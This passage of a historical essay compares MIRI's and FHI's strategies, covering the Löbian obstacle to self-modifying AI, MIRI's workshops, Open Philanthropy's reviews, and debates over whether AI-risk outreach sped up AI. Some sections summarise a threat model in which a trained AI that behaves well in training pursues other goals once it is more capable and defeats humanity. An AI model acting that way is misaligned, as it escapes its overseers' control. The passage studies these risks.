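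MIRI gave several reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research, which tries to work out how AI will develop and what people can do about it. Few people could do good strategic research, and much of what they needed to know had never been written down. Readers also had to accept several controversial assumptions before strategic research would interest them. A mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem quickly, and might enjoy working on it without caring about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, commented on it within hours.

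This was impressive, but Gowers's interest in a result in logic did not mean that he was interested in MIRI's reasons for wanting it. MIRI may have been right that mathematics would gain academic attention more easily, but it still had to show that the mathematics would help make AI safe.

The change was also less complete than the strategy suggests. What MIRI counted as strategic or expository research in 2013 included 23 blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, along with four papers it published itself, four written for journals and the four delayed Springer chapters. Muehlhauser concluded at the end of the year that explaining finished work was usually worth more per hour than doing new strategic research, because MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of ideas that nobody had written up clearly. An interview took only a few hours of staff time, whereas an in-depth blog post took between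 10 and 60. He planned to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014.

### A machine that cannot trust its own proofs

One of MIRI's main research problems in 2013 was how a machine could safely rewrite itself. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) describes a simple version, in which an AI acts only if it can prove, in some system of formal logic, that the action will lead to a good outcome. The AI is considering whether to replace itself with a faster version that has the same goals and follows the same rule.

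The AI can work out that the new version will only do things the new version has proved to be good. To approve the new version, the AI also has to conclude that whatever the new version proves to be good really is good. This looks harmless because the AI already relies on proofs in the same system.

However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Take a formal system that is strong enough to do arithmetic, and any statement P. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove

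"If P is provable, then P is true,"

then it can prove P itself. Now let P be 0 = 1. A system that could prove that all its proofs were reliable would be able to prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. So a system that proves its own reliability proves nonsense as well, and a consistent system can never do it. The AI cannot justify trusting a successor that reasons in exactly the same way.

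The AI could build a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would have to build something weaker again, and after enough generations the system might have little strength left. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on how to avoid this. They wanted agents that could approve very similar successors indefinitely, like identical tiles covering a floor. They found partial workarounds but no complete solution.

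Fallenstein, who attended several of MIRI's workshops, expected a real AI to be uncertain about most things and to use probabilities rather than prove that each of its actions was good. But it might rewrite itself a billion times, and a mistake in any rewrite could change its goals permanently. Keeping the risk at each rewrite below one in 100 billion would give it a 99% chance of avoiding any mistake. Nobody could establish such a low risk by experiment, because the first rewrites would have to remain safe once the machine was far more powerful than anything available for testing. Fallenstein thought formal proof was the only known way to be so confident.

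Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford who worked on machine learning, would have started with statistics instead. He suggested looking for a process whose possible failures are strongly correlated. If they mostly happen together, a billion steps do not amount to a billion separate chances of disaster, and the total risk can stay small for a very long time. Fallenstein agreed this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need something close to proof.

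They disagreed partly about what future AI would look like. In 2013 the most capable systems already used machine learning rather than logic. Fallenstein hoped only that the work would "lead to insights that lead to insights" that someone could eventually use, and admitted that this was riskier than most research. The alternative was to wait until people understood how advanced AI would work, but by then there might not be enough time to make it safe.

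Löb's theorem could also be useful. Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. They considered programs that can read each other's code. One of these cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. Two copies of this program cooperate when they play each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The copies can prove that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen, because both would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that mutual cooperation will happen.

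### Five workshops

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The first, in April, lasted three weeks and covered as many problems as possible, to find out which were tractable and who was good at them. The others each lasted a week and dealt with narrower subjects, such as decision theory and self-reference. FHI hosted the November workshop at Oxford. MIRI expected a small workshop to cost about $5,000, so workshops were a much cheaper way to try out researchers than hiring them.

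According to Muehlhauser's review of the year for MIRI, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. Almost all were under 30, and three were women. MIRI also began inviting applications on its website in June, and by the end of the year it had received 227 serious ones. It judged 60 of them promising and had yet to process another 47. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of these 23, so in seven months it had found roughly a dozen capable people through an open form whom it might otherwise have missed.

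The December workshop alone produced seven technical reports, and through the workshops MIRI found two people it expected to hire in 2014. Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years, though this left out work Yudkowsky had never made public.

MIRI was still a rather odd research institute. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended this by arguing that capable administrators were easier to find, and that they could spare researchers the teaching and grant-writing that universities required of them. He expected the balance to improve as MIRI hired more researchers.

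He was less satisfied with how outsiders received the work. The workshops had introduced many people to MIRI's problems, but fewer than he had hoped had gone on to work on them independently. The top researchers MIRI wanted to work with most often complained to him that its research was not formal enough, or was too unclear to understand without more effort than they were willing to make. He had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" two years earlier.

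Muehlhauser had also found related academic work on every problem that Yudkowsky had described, from voting theory to software that hands control back to people. He thought this work had not produced good solutions, but it showed that researchers could present their work on Friendly AI as ordinary computer science, logic or economics. But he had noticed that people who did so tended to work on questions that suited a journal but were of no use to MIRI. The best contributions came from people explicitly thinking about Friendly AI. This weakened one argument for mathematics, that people could help without sharing MIRI's concerns.

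### Doubts about the mathematics

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question the new strategy. He brought Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing a list of results to a careless project about to build an AI. He thought whoever built it would need to have taken safety seriously from the beginning.

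Muehlhauser had more varied reasons. He expected technical work to attract more brilliant people than strategic work would, and he wanted those people to then think about strategy too. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*. He also pointed out that other organisations had taken over much of what MIRI used to do.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that safety had to be built in from the ground up. Amodei imagined Google building a system within 10 or 20 years that learned to see as well as people do, using statistical methods that left nobody able to understand exactly how it worked. He did not see why containing such a system would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that he would be fairly comfortable with it if it only supplied information and the part controlling the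 AI's goals and self-modification was much more rigorous.

This was a reasonable answer if a future AI would have separate parts for perceiving the world and choosing what to do. It is less useful for an AI that learns to do both in a single network, which is how companies later built their most capable systems.

In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers might come from differences in culture and style, rather than the inferential distance Yudkowsky had written about. In the summary MIRI (2014) released, Steinhardt says he would begin with the damage badly engineered systems can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about the approach. An engineer would probably have found it easier to accept, since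 it did not start with superintelligence.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky was by then running, looked at MIRI's research in much more detail. It found the work especially difficult to evaluate, so it asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review five of the papers and results from 2015–2016 that MIRI considered its best. All five belonged to the "Agent Foundations" agenda, which continued the work MIRI had begun in its 2013 workshops. One reviewer spent about a hundred hours on the material.

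Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports that its technical advisers thought MIRI's agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research. The consensus was that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the output it had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

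Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It thought that MIRI's research might improve, that MIRI had recognised the problem of giving machines the right values unusually early, and that MIRI had increased the number of people working on that problem. The last two reasons had at least as much to do with MIRI's years of outreach as with its mathematics. MIRI (2016) described the award as its largest grant to date and said there was a strong chance of renewal.

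The following year, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. It recalled that it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality hard to judge. One reason it gave more was that a leading machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's paper on "logical induction", which is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A single expert's opinion is limited evidence, but it was the sort of endorsement that Karnofsky had asked for in 2011, and MIRI had done about four years of technical work to get it.

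### Research that stayed private

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research that involved much more programming. In November 2018 Soares, by then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. The staff worried that some results might help other people build powerful AI sooner. They also wanted researchers to think without first asking whether an idea would be safe to publish, and to spend less time explaining their work.

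In 2011 the staff had already told Karnofsky that they worried about helping others. But MIRI had turned to mathematics partly because other researchers could understand and check it. After 2018, they could not check most of the new work. Funders had to rely on MIRI's reputation, and some were willing to. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to the institute up to then.

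That December, Soares wrote that the research push had largely failed, in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the ideas were poor or the problem was too difficult, because so little of the work is public. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, supporting smaller research projects and writing up its general views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he did not see a way out of the situation through hard work alone.

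### Back to the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had worked there since the workshops of 2013. MIRI now thought that technical research on AI safety was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until they understood it much better. If they would not agree yet, MIRI hoped they would at least build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

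Bourgon said that the public had reacted much better than MIRI expected. After ChatGPT came out, many more people were willing to discuss the danger. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and for a week the article was the magazine's most-read page. That year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

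Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed with the priorities and wrote in a note to the announcement that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. She thought that technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, would do more to persuade government scientists and AI companies than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Critics had told the Singularity Institute something similar more than ten years earlier.

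MIRI had left outreach partly to FHI in 2013, but FHI closed three months after the announcement. MIRI's remaining Agent Foundations researchers left in 2024 to work independently, which ended most of the programme that had begun with the workshops.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies now grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a network performs well, but they do not choose the goals it ends up with and cannot identify those goals from the numbers. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, an AI that behaved well in training might pursue very different goals once it had more options. If it were also far more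 capable than humans, humans would lose any conflict with it.

This argument is based on a worry that Yudkowsky had described in 2008, that a machine may learn something other than what its makers intended, but he and Soares could now point to systems that readers used every day. The argument does not use Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

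The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. *The Guardian*'s reviewer praised its clarity, while *New Scientist*'s found it readable but thought the argument fatally flawed. *The Atlantic*'s reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case based on evidence.

Some of the more useful criticism came from people who already worried about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied too much on the comparison with evolution, since AI companies can test and correct their systems and evolution cannot. He also thought they assumed too sudden a jump from present AI to superintelligence. If progress is gradual, people may learn from failures before they become fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the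 methods people develop on weaker systems will stop working on the first system powerful enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to Steinhardt in 2013, saying he distrusted statistical tests because a superintelligence would face situations unlike any in the tests.

MIRI entered 2026 as an organisation for policy and public communication, still calling for an international halt. In December 2025 it had opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a $6 million target. Most of the research it still does is about how governments could make a halt work. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and let inspectors monitor large collections of chips.

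## Judging what each strategy achieved

FHI clearly did better than the Singularity Institute at getting academics to cite its work. The evidence is much more even on which did better at attracting people and money and at influencing the companies that now build AI, and much of that evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer.

Each strategy's achievement is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so people count more visible things, such as citations, recruits and donations.

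### Sotala's count

Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* is a useful starting point because it covers only what each organisation produced, leaving out fundraising and hiring. He took FHI's achievements from its own report on them and the Singularity Institute's mostly from its blog.

| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 papers |
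| Citations to them | 59 | 1 |
| Other writing | 3 books, 34 book chapters | The Sequences |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Money | About $711,000 in the year to September 2009 (a reader's estimate) | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |

The ratio of 59 citations to one is less decisive than it looks because it depends heavily on a single article. Bostrom and Sandberg's overview of cognitive enhancement had 39 of the 59 citations, and it had more time to collect them because a draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006. The other 21 articles had 20 citations between them. The most cited of these was "Probing the Improbable", with five.

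Sotala added one work that FHI's report had left out, a long study of copying a human brain into software. It had 15 citations, three times as many as "Probing the Improbable", although FHI had published it only as a technical report on its own website. This suggests that careful work, at least from Oxford, could find academic readers without appearing in a journal.

Money explains little of the gap. The Institute's revenue averaged $527,000 over the two years, so FHI had perhaps a third more. Neither organization could spend all its money on research. One reader pointed out that FHI had to pay the university for its offices and services, while some of the Institute's revenue came from the Summit and was spent on running it. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, fees and sponsorship roughly kept pace with the Summit's rising costs, and the event made a surplus in 2010.

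A donor also needs to know what the next donation would buy, which may be quite different from what the average past donation bought. Readers of Sotala's comparison cited Carl Shulman's estimate that $200,000 would pay for a researcher at FHI for two years, and that one in every two or three hires would turn out about as well as Sandberg or Ord. If so, two years of one such researcher would cost a donor $400,000–600,000. Nobody offered a similar estimate for the Singularity Institute, which was changing so fast that its record was a poor guide to its future. Sotala noted that Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and that Goertzel had left.

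Sotala thought FHI's achievements were "a lot more impressive overall", but found it hard to say which organisation deserved his money, since FHI was less focused on AI.

### What the count left out

Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* were probably not in the count, although the book came out in 2008. Sotala took his 15 papers from the Institute's publications page and found that only one had ever been cited. The chapters already had citations by 2011, so they can hardly have been among the other 14. They were probably left out because the Institute dated them earlier. *SIAI—An Examination* lists them among its milestones for 2005.

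The book is missing from FHI's side too. The "3 books" were the hardback and paperback of one book on human enhancement and a paperback of Bostrom's 2002 book. FHI's report covered only two years and did not mention the July 2008 conference either, so the period it covered probably began after that summer. The count therefore compares two years of FHI's work with three of the Institute's. If Sotala had included the book, he would have had to decide who should get credit for a chapter that the Institute paid for and FHI's director edited.

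The two lists of papers also differed quite a bit. Four of the Institute's 15 were software, talks or working papers. FHI had picked its 22 articles as highlights, and many had nothing to do with extinction. One commenter noticed that a former FHI researcher had written about John Locke's answer to a puzzle in the philosophy of perception. Another wondered how much of the work the researchers would have done anyway, since academics who join an institute often adjust their existing plans only slightly to fit its aims. This concern applies most to the research associates, whom FHI did not pay.

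The Institute got no credit in the count for the Sequences or the Harry Potter novel. A commenter suspected that people focused on citations because they are easier to count than converts. The warning was fair, but converts are not always easy to identify either. Sotala listed the Institute's Visiting Fellows, and a reader objected that hosting visitors is an input, since the fellows could all have sat around doing nothing.

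FHI had more citations, but it also had more lectures and media appearances, so it was ahead on some measures of outreach too. Commenters disagreed about the value of the outreach. One thought that coverage of the Summit had concentrated on Kurzweil's ideas. Another, who had seen registration records for the New York Summit, replied that its audience included many investors, scientists and entrepreneurs. The same commenter said that journalists who called FHI often wanted a quotation about something peripheral.

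### Citations since 2011

Sotala doubted that his citation figures meant much, because researchers had had little time to cite papers from 2010. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) supports his doubt with evidence from another field. It covers 60,917 articles on charities and giving, about 21% of which had no recorded citations by the end of 2023, although some were decades old. The Institute's 14 uncited papers, all three years old or less, were disappointing but not very strange. The study also warns against using citations to compare different fields. That is a problem for Sotala's total, because the ethics of enhancement was an established subject with many people who could cite an overview, and the theory of Friendly AI was not.

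For writing on AI risk, 2011 was an especially bad time to measure influence, because the potential audience was about to become much larger. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) examines papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and finds that citations grew slowly at first, began to accelerate after 2013 and rose most sharply after 2015. Google Scholar now shows hundreds of citations for Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and thousands for *Superintelligence*. The Singularity Institute's record therefore looks much better than it did to Sotala, but its most successful academic work of that period is still a chapter in a book that Bostrom edited.

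The size of the field is a wider measure. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, with about 150 new ones appearing each year. They grouped documents that cite many of the same works into ten clusters, several of which match particular dangers such as AI, pandemics and climate change.

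This is good evidence that FHI's vocabulary caught on. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper, and FHI's book and conference did a lot to spread the other term. But a search for these two terms will find the people who learned them from FHI or its readers. It will miss technical AI safety papers that never mention extinction, and nearly everything on LessWrong. It also cannot show what would have happened without FHI. People were already studying asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and might have come together under a different name.

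Jehn and colleagues also found that a small group of authors wrote a large share of the documents and most of the research came from the United States and Britain. Twenty years after FHI's founding, existential risk was a recognised but still small subject.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Citations reveal little about how people came to work on these risks. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 to find out what had helped people into "longtermist" work. Such work aims to improve the long-run future and includes reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. *Introduction & Takeaways*, by Eli Rose, reports the main results. Rose worked on the survey at Open Philanthropy with Claire Zabel, who led its grants in this area.

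They invited 242 people and 217 replied. Respondents first named up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do in their careers, then rated 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups. An influence earned one point if it had slightly helped someone, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale if it had hindered them. Rose also weighted the answers by how valuable Open Philanthropy's advisers expected each person's career to be.

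FHI, Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works were in the group that did best on several measures. That group also included the philosopher Peter Singer's works, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) were in a second group, which did well on only some measures. Rose did not rank the influences within each group. MIRI was in neither group, partly because respondents rated Yudkowsky's writing separately.

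No influence received more than 10% of the points. When respondents named their most important influences without a list to choose from, CFAR and FHI came fourth and fifth, but fewer than 16 of the 217 people named either one. Many answers, such as a supportive family or an altruistic temperament, had nothing to do with either institute.

When Rose included conversations with particular people, these received about 30% of the credit and organisations about 40%. Books, blogs and other writing received about 15%. The academic papers and the essays may therefore have had less direct influence than the people who had read them. A student who joined a university group because its organiser admired *Superintelligence* would probably have credited the group.

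### First contact and later influence

Rose also read each person's account of how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. Roughly a quarter of respondents did so through personal contacts, the most common route. About 4% first heard of the ideas in a class at school or university, and Rose was surprised that fewer had started with Bostrom's work. So at most eight or nine of the 217 people started with Bostrom, yet his works were among the strongest influences overall.

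This fits what Muehlhauser's two informal surveys suggested. It also means that asking people about first contact, as he did for his tally, tends to make outreach look better than asking them what changed their careers.

Some of Rose's decisions about credit were difficult. If a friend casually recommended the Harry Potter novel and the respondent loved it, finished it and went on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Several people first learned of the ideas from the blog *Wait But Why*, whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. Rose counted them under the blog, but they could reasonably have been counted as a success for Bostrom's book, which the post explained to people who might never have opened it.

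The same year, the research group Rethink Priorities ran a survey open to anyone involved in effective altruism, and about ten times as many people answered it as had answered Open Philanthropy's. When Rose compared the results, personal contacts ranked first in both surveys, but Open Philanthropy's respondents were more likely to have come from LessWrong or the novel. The novel may therefore have been better at attracting people whom funders later considered promising than at bringing large numbers into effective altruism. The difference was not large, though, and Open Philanthropy's advisers may have known more people from LessWrong.

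In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, people more involved in the community were more likely to name personal contacts as a good influence, but also more likely to name them as a bad one.

### Who was asked

Rose is open about the survey's weaknesses. Open Philanthropy chose people whom it or its advisers already knew and thought likely to do a lot of good. Respondents also had to be familiar with effective altruism or close to someone in the community. Open Philanthropy probably would not have invited an AI researcher who had read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and started working on safety but had no contact with effective altruists, or a civil servant who had heard Ord speak. The survey therefore understates the importance of academic publication, because reaching people outside the community was one of its main advantages.

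The survey also missed people whom the essays or papers had put off entirely. Rose counted ten influences connected with the rationality community among the 34, and although some were well liked, they tended to get more negative reactions than the others. Since these reactions came from people who had chosen this career, the effect on people who had not was probably worse.

Open Philanthropy mainly surveyed people who had come to its attention since about 2017, and most of the influences they described dated from 2015–2018. That was just after the publication of *Superintelligence* and the end of the novel, when FHI was growing quickly and MIRI was working on mathematics. The period seems likely to favour FHI over MIRI as an organisation. The survey contains almost nothing about the Summits or FHI's early papers, and it is too old to cover anyone who became interested in AI after ChatGPT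 came out in November 2022.

Some answers depended on how Rose asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. It ran the survey, knew who had given each answer, and had funded many of the people and projects involved. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking. In a sample of 50 respondents, about one in five gave lists that contradicted each other.

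The measure of success also depended on opinion. OpenAI scored well because its employees tended to say that working there had increased the good they could do, and Open Philanthropy's advisers gave many of those employees high weights. Someone who believes that OpenAI has made the world less safe would want to subtract those points.

### Jaan Tallinn's account

No comparable survey of donors exists, so the evidence about money is mainly what a few rich people have said. Tallinn's account is one of the most useful because he gave it in 2011, before anyone knew how things would turn out. When Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the Institute by telephone, Karnofsky asked whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safe. Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research, and that he thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly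 AI in the first place.

The Singularity Institute was the first group to alert Tallinn to the problem, and he found that AI developers were often unaware of it. This is strong evidence that outreach could win over a donor. Tallinn had programmed computers for most of his life, so he could judge some of the argument for himself. He put his chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and compared his situation to having a terminal disease. He saw little sense in waiting for the Institute to publish something more impressive.

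Tallinn, the Institute's most important convert, gave it credit for outreach but hoped it would do more research. When Karnofsky asked him to choose, he said that tools for making AI safer were "clearly" more valuable than raising awareness. He suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a machine if it started to behave unexpectedly, as an example. He also thought the Institute had enough money for what it was doing, and wanted it to work out how more money could speed up the search for answers.

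Tallinn's later giving went well beyond the Institute. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, and helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference. A good part of the academic field therefore depended on a man the Institute had reached through its informal methods. He might have come across Bostrom's papers eventually, but in 2011 he did not credit them with drawing his attention.

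Karnofsky, who eventually controlled far more money, needed *Superintelligence* and several other things to change his mind. He explained this in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which also describes how he had come to think more highly of the ideas and people in effective altruism, and had reconsidered how much weight to give metrics and "feedback loops" when choosing what to support. In 2011 he had wanted the Institute to show measurable achievements. By 2016 his idea of good evidence had changed, so his shift cannot be explained simply by publication supplying the evidence he had asked for.

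Convenience could matter too, at least for small donors. One American reader of Sotala's comparison considered donating to FHI but gave up after finding that he would have to go through a separate organisation and write in FHI's name.

### Sam Altman on Yudkowsky

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the most striking claim for the influence of Yudkowsky's outreach when he wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

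Yudkowsky was by then calling for companies like Altman's to stop, so Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit. The claim that he did "more than anyone else" is hard to believe, since he did not build any of the systems. But Altman knows why he started OpenAI, and other evidence supports the more modest parts of his claim. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Thiel in turn talked to Altman about DeepMind's progress, so Yudkowsky could have influenced OpenAI through Thiel as well as directly.

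Altman's other recollections suggest that he was undecided enough about starting OpenAI that one more person taking the idea seriously could have made a difference. He told Bloomberg, as reported by Fortune (2025), that people in 2014 were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a project to build AGI. Barchart quotes him as saying "we got very close to not starting OpenAI". He was running Y Combinator at the time, had plenty of promising start-ups to work on, and thought DeepMind was impossibly far ahead.

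However, the same is true of everything else that pushed Altman in that direction. He had read *Superintelligence* and recommended it. Musk, who was worried about Google's control of DeepMind, offered money and a famous name. If the decision was that close, several of these influences may have been necessary, and each would then have had a large counterfactual effect.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

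If Altman is even partly right, the people who warned about AI helped to start two of the leading companies building it. Critics accuse them of hastening the danger by convincing ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful.

Dario Amodei raised a more general version of this worry on the 2011 call with Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought its ideas were so vague that the bomb might look quite different from what anyone expected, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He doubted the Institute's concepts rather than its choice of friends. Ten years later he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, also in the hope of making AI safer, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment.

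The charge of encouraging AGI development applies to academic publication as well as outreach. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, but Musk and Altman both praised *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, before they founded OpenAI. Academic publication may even have made AGI more tempting, since it made it look respectable to work on.

One reply is that AI would have advanced at much the same speed anyway. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* attributes the rapid growth in citations after 2013 to the successful use of the technology. Much of that success followed a 2012 neural network for recognising images, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Neither institute contributed to their work. Google was also investing heavily in neural networks. According to Fortune, Altman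 still had to pursue Sutskever to get the expertise OpenAI needed.

This reply is fairly convincing about whether powerful AI would have been built at all, but less so about when, and about how many companies would have competed to build it. Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots before ChatGPT, and might have moved more slowly without OpenAI. Yudkowsky himself has argued that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances by destroying an early spirit of cooperation among the people concerned.

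Altman defends an early start as safer. He argues that if companies build powerful AI while computing power is still scarce, its abilities will grow gradually and society will have time to adjust. If they wait, someone may use a large stock of cheap chips to make a sudden jump. The argument has some merit, but ChatGPT's success also led companies to spend vastly more on chips, which reduces the scarcity his argument depends on.

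Others point out that the warnings also influenced who built AI. Shane Legg of DeepMind was worried about extinction from the start, and the large AI companies all came to employ people to work on safety. Without the two institutes, similar companies might have existed but employed fewer such people. Having more of them could well be worth some acceleration of AI development, although that depends on whether they can change what their employers do.

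Training AI on human judgements shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues showed that people could teach a machine a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. Christiano had worked on MIRI's mathematics, Leike had been at FHI and Legg had spoken at the Summit. The researchers hoped the method would help people control advanced AI. It later made language models much better at following instructions, which helped turn them into popular products. Anyone who credits the two institutes with this as safety research should also count its effect on the race.

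Supporters of outreach should judge its good and bad results by the same standard, rather than crediting it for the recruits while treating the companies as inevitable. If Altman would have founded OpenAI without hearing of Yudkowsky, then many of the researchers who credit the Sequences would probably have started working on AI safety without reading them.

### Shared funders and forums

Some critics think the two institutes persuaded a community that was too ready to agree with them. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in the journal *First Monday* that AI safety had become an "epistemic community", a group that produces knowledge and recruits people in ways that reinforce each other. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and research. A newcomer might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that recommends working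 on it, win a prize from a funder worried about it, and then publish on the same forum.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at FHI and its sister institute in Cambridge, had made related criticisms in 2021. They thought that the study of existential risk relied too much on the assumptions of a small group who expected technology to bring an extremely good future. They also said that some colleagues had worried that publishing the criticism would cost them funding. Kemp also co-wrote the study by Jehn and colleagues, which recommends closer links with neighbouring fields and more diversity among researchers.

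These criticisms matter because agreement between the two institutes was weak evidence that either was right. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute and edited Yudkowsky's chapters, MIRI's staff commented on Bostrom's book, and Open Philanthropy funded both organisations. Open Philanthropy's survey had some of the same weakness. The funder asked people it thought promising which influences had helped them, and many named organisations that it paid for. Even if the answers were honest, they cannot show that Open Philanthropy was right about who was promising.

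The Singularity Institute was not entirely insulated from criticism. Some of the harshest appeared on LessWrong, where Karnofsky's critique was widely read. Open Philanthropy later paid outside academics to review the mathematics of the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, and published their rather unflattering conclusions. Forum readers can also find mistakes faster than journal referees, but few of them reject the basic assumptions, since most people who do so don't spend time on the forum. Referees at a philosophy journal were more likely to be outsiders, which was an advantage of FHI's approach. But FHI's edited volumes and technical reports did not go through the same review, and by the time FHI was best known, it no longer depended much on journals.

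### Publication, outreach or both

The strongest case for publication is that it reached people who needed a reason to trust the source. *Superintelligence* reached reviewers, scientists and funders who had ignored or rejected the same concerns when they appeared on a website. An academic field took its name from FHI's terminology, and FHI's staff could advise governments. The Sequences could have achieved almost none of this.

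The case for outreach is strongest for people who had not yet heard of the problem. Outreach led Tallinn to donate, and Yudkowsky's writing did as well as Bostrom's in a funder's survey years later. Outreach also started earlier, when the subject had few supporters, and an additional one probably made more difference in 2009 than in 2019.

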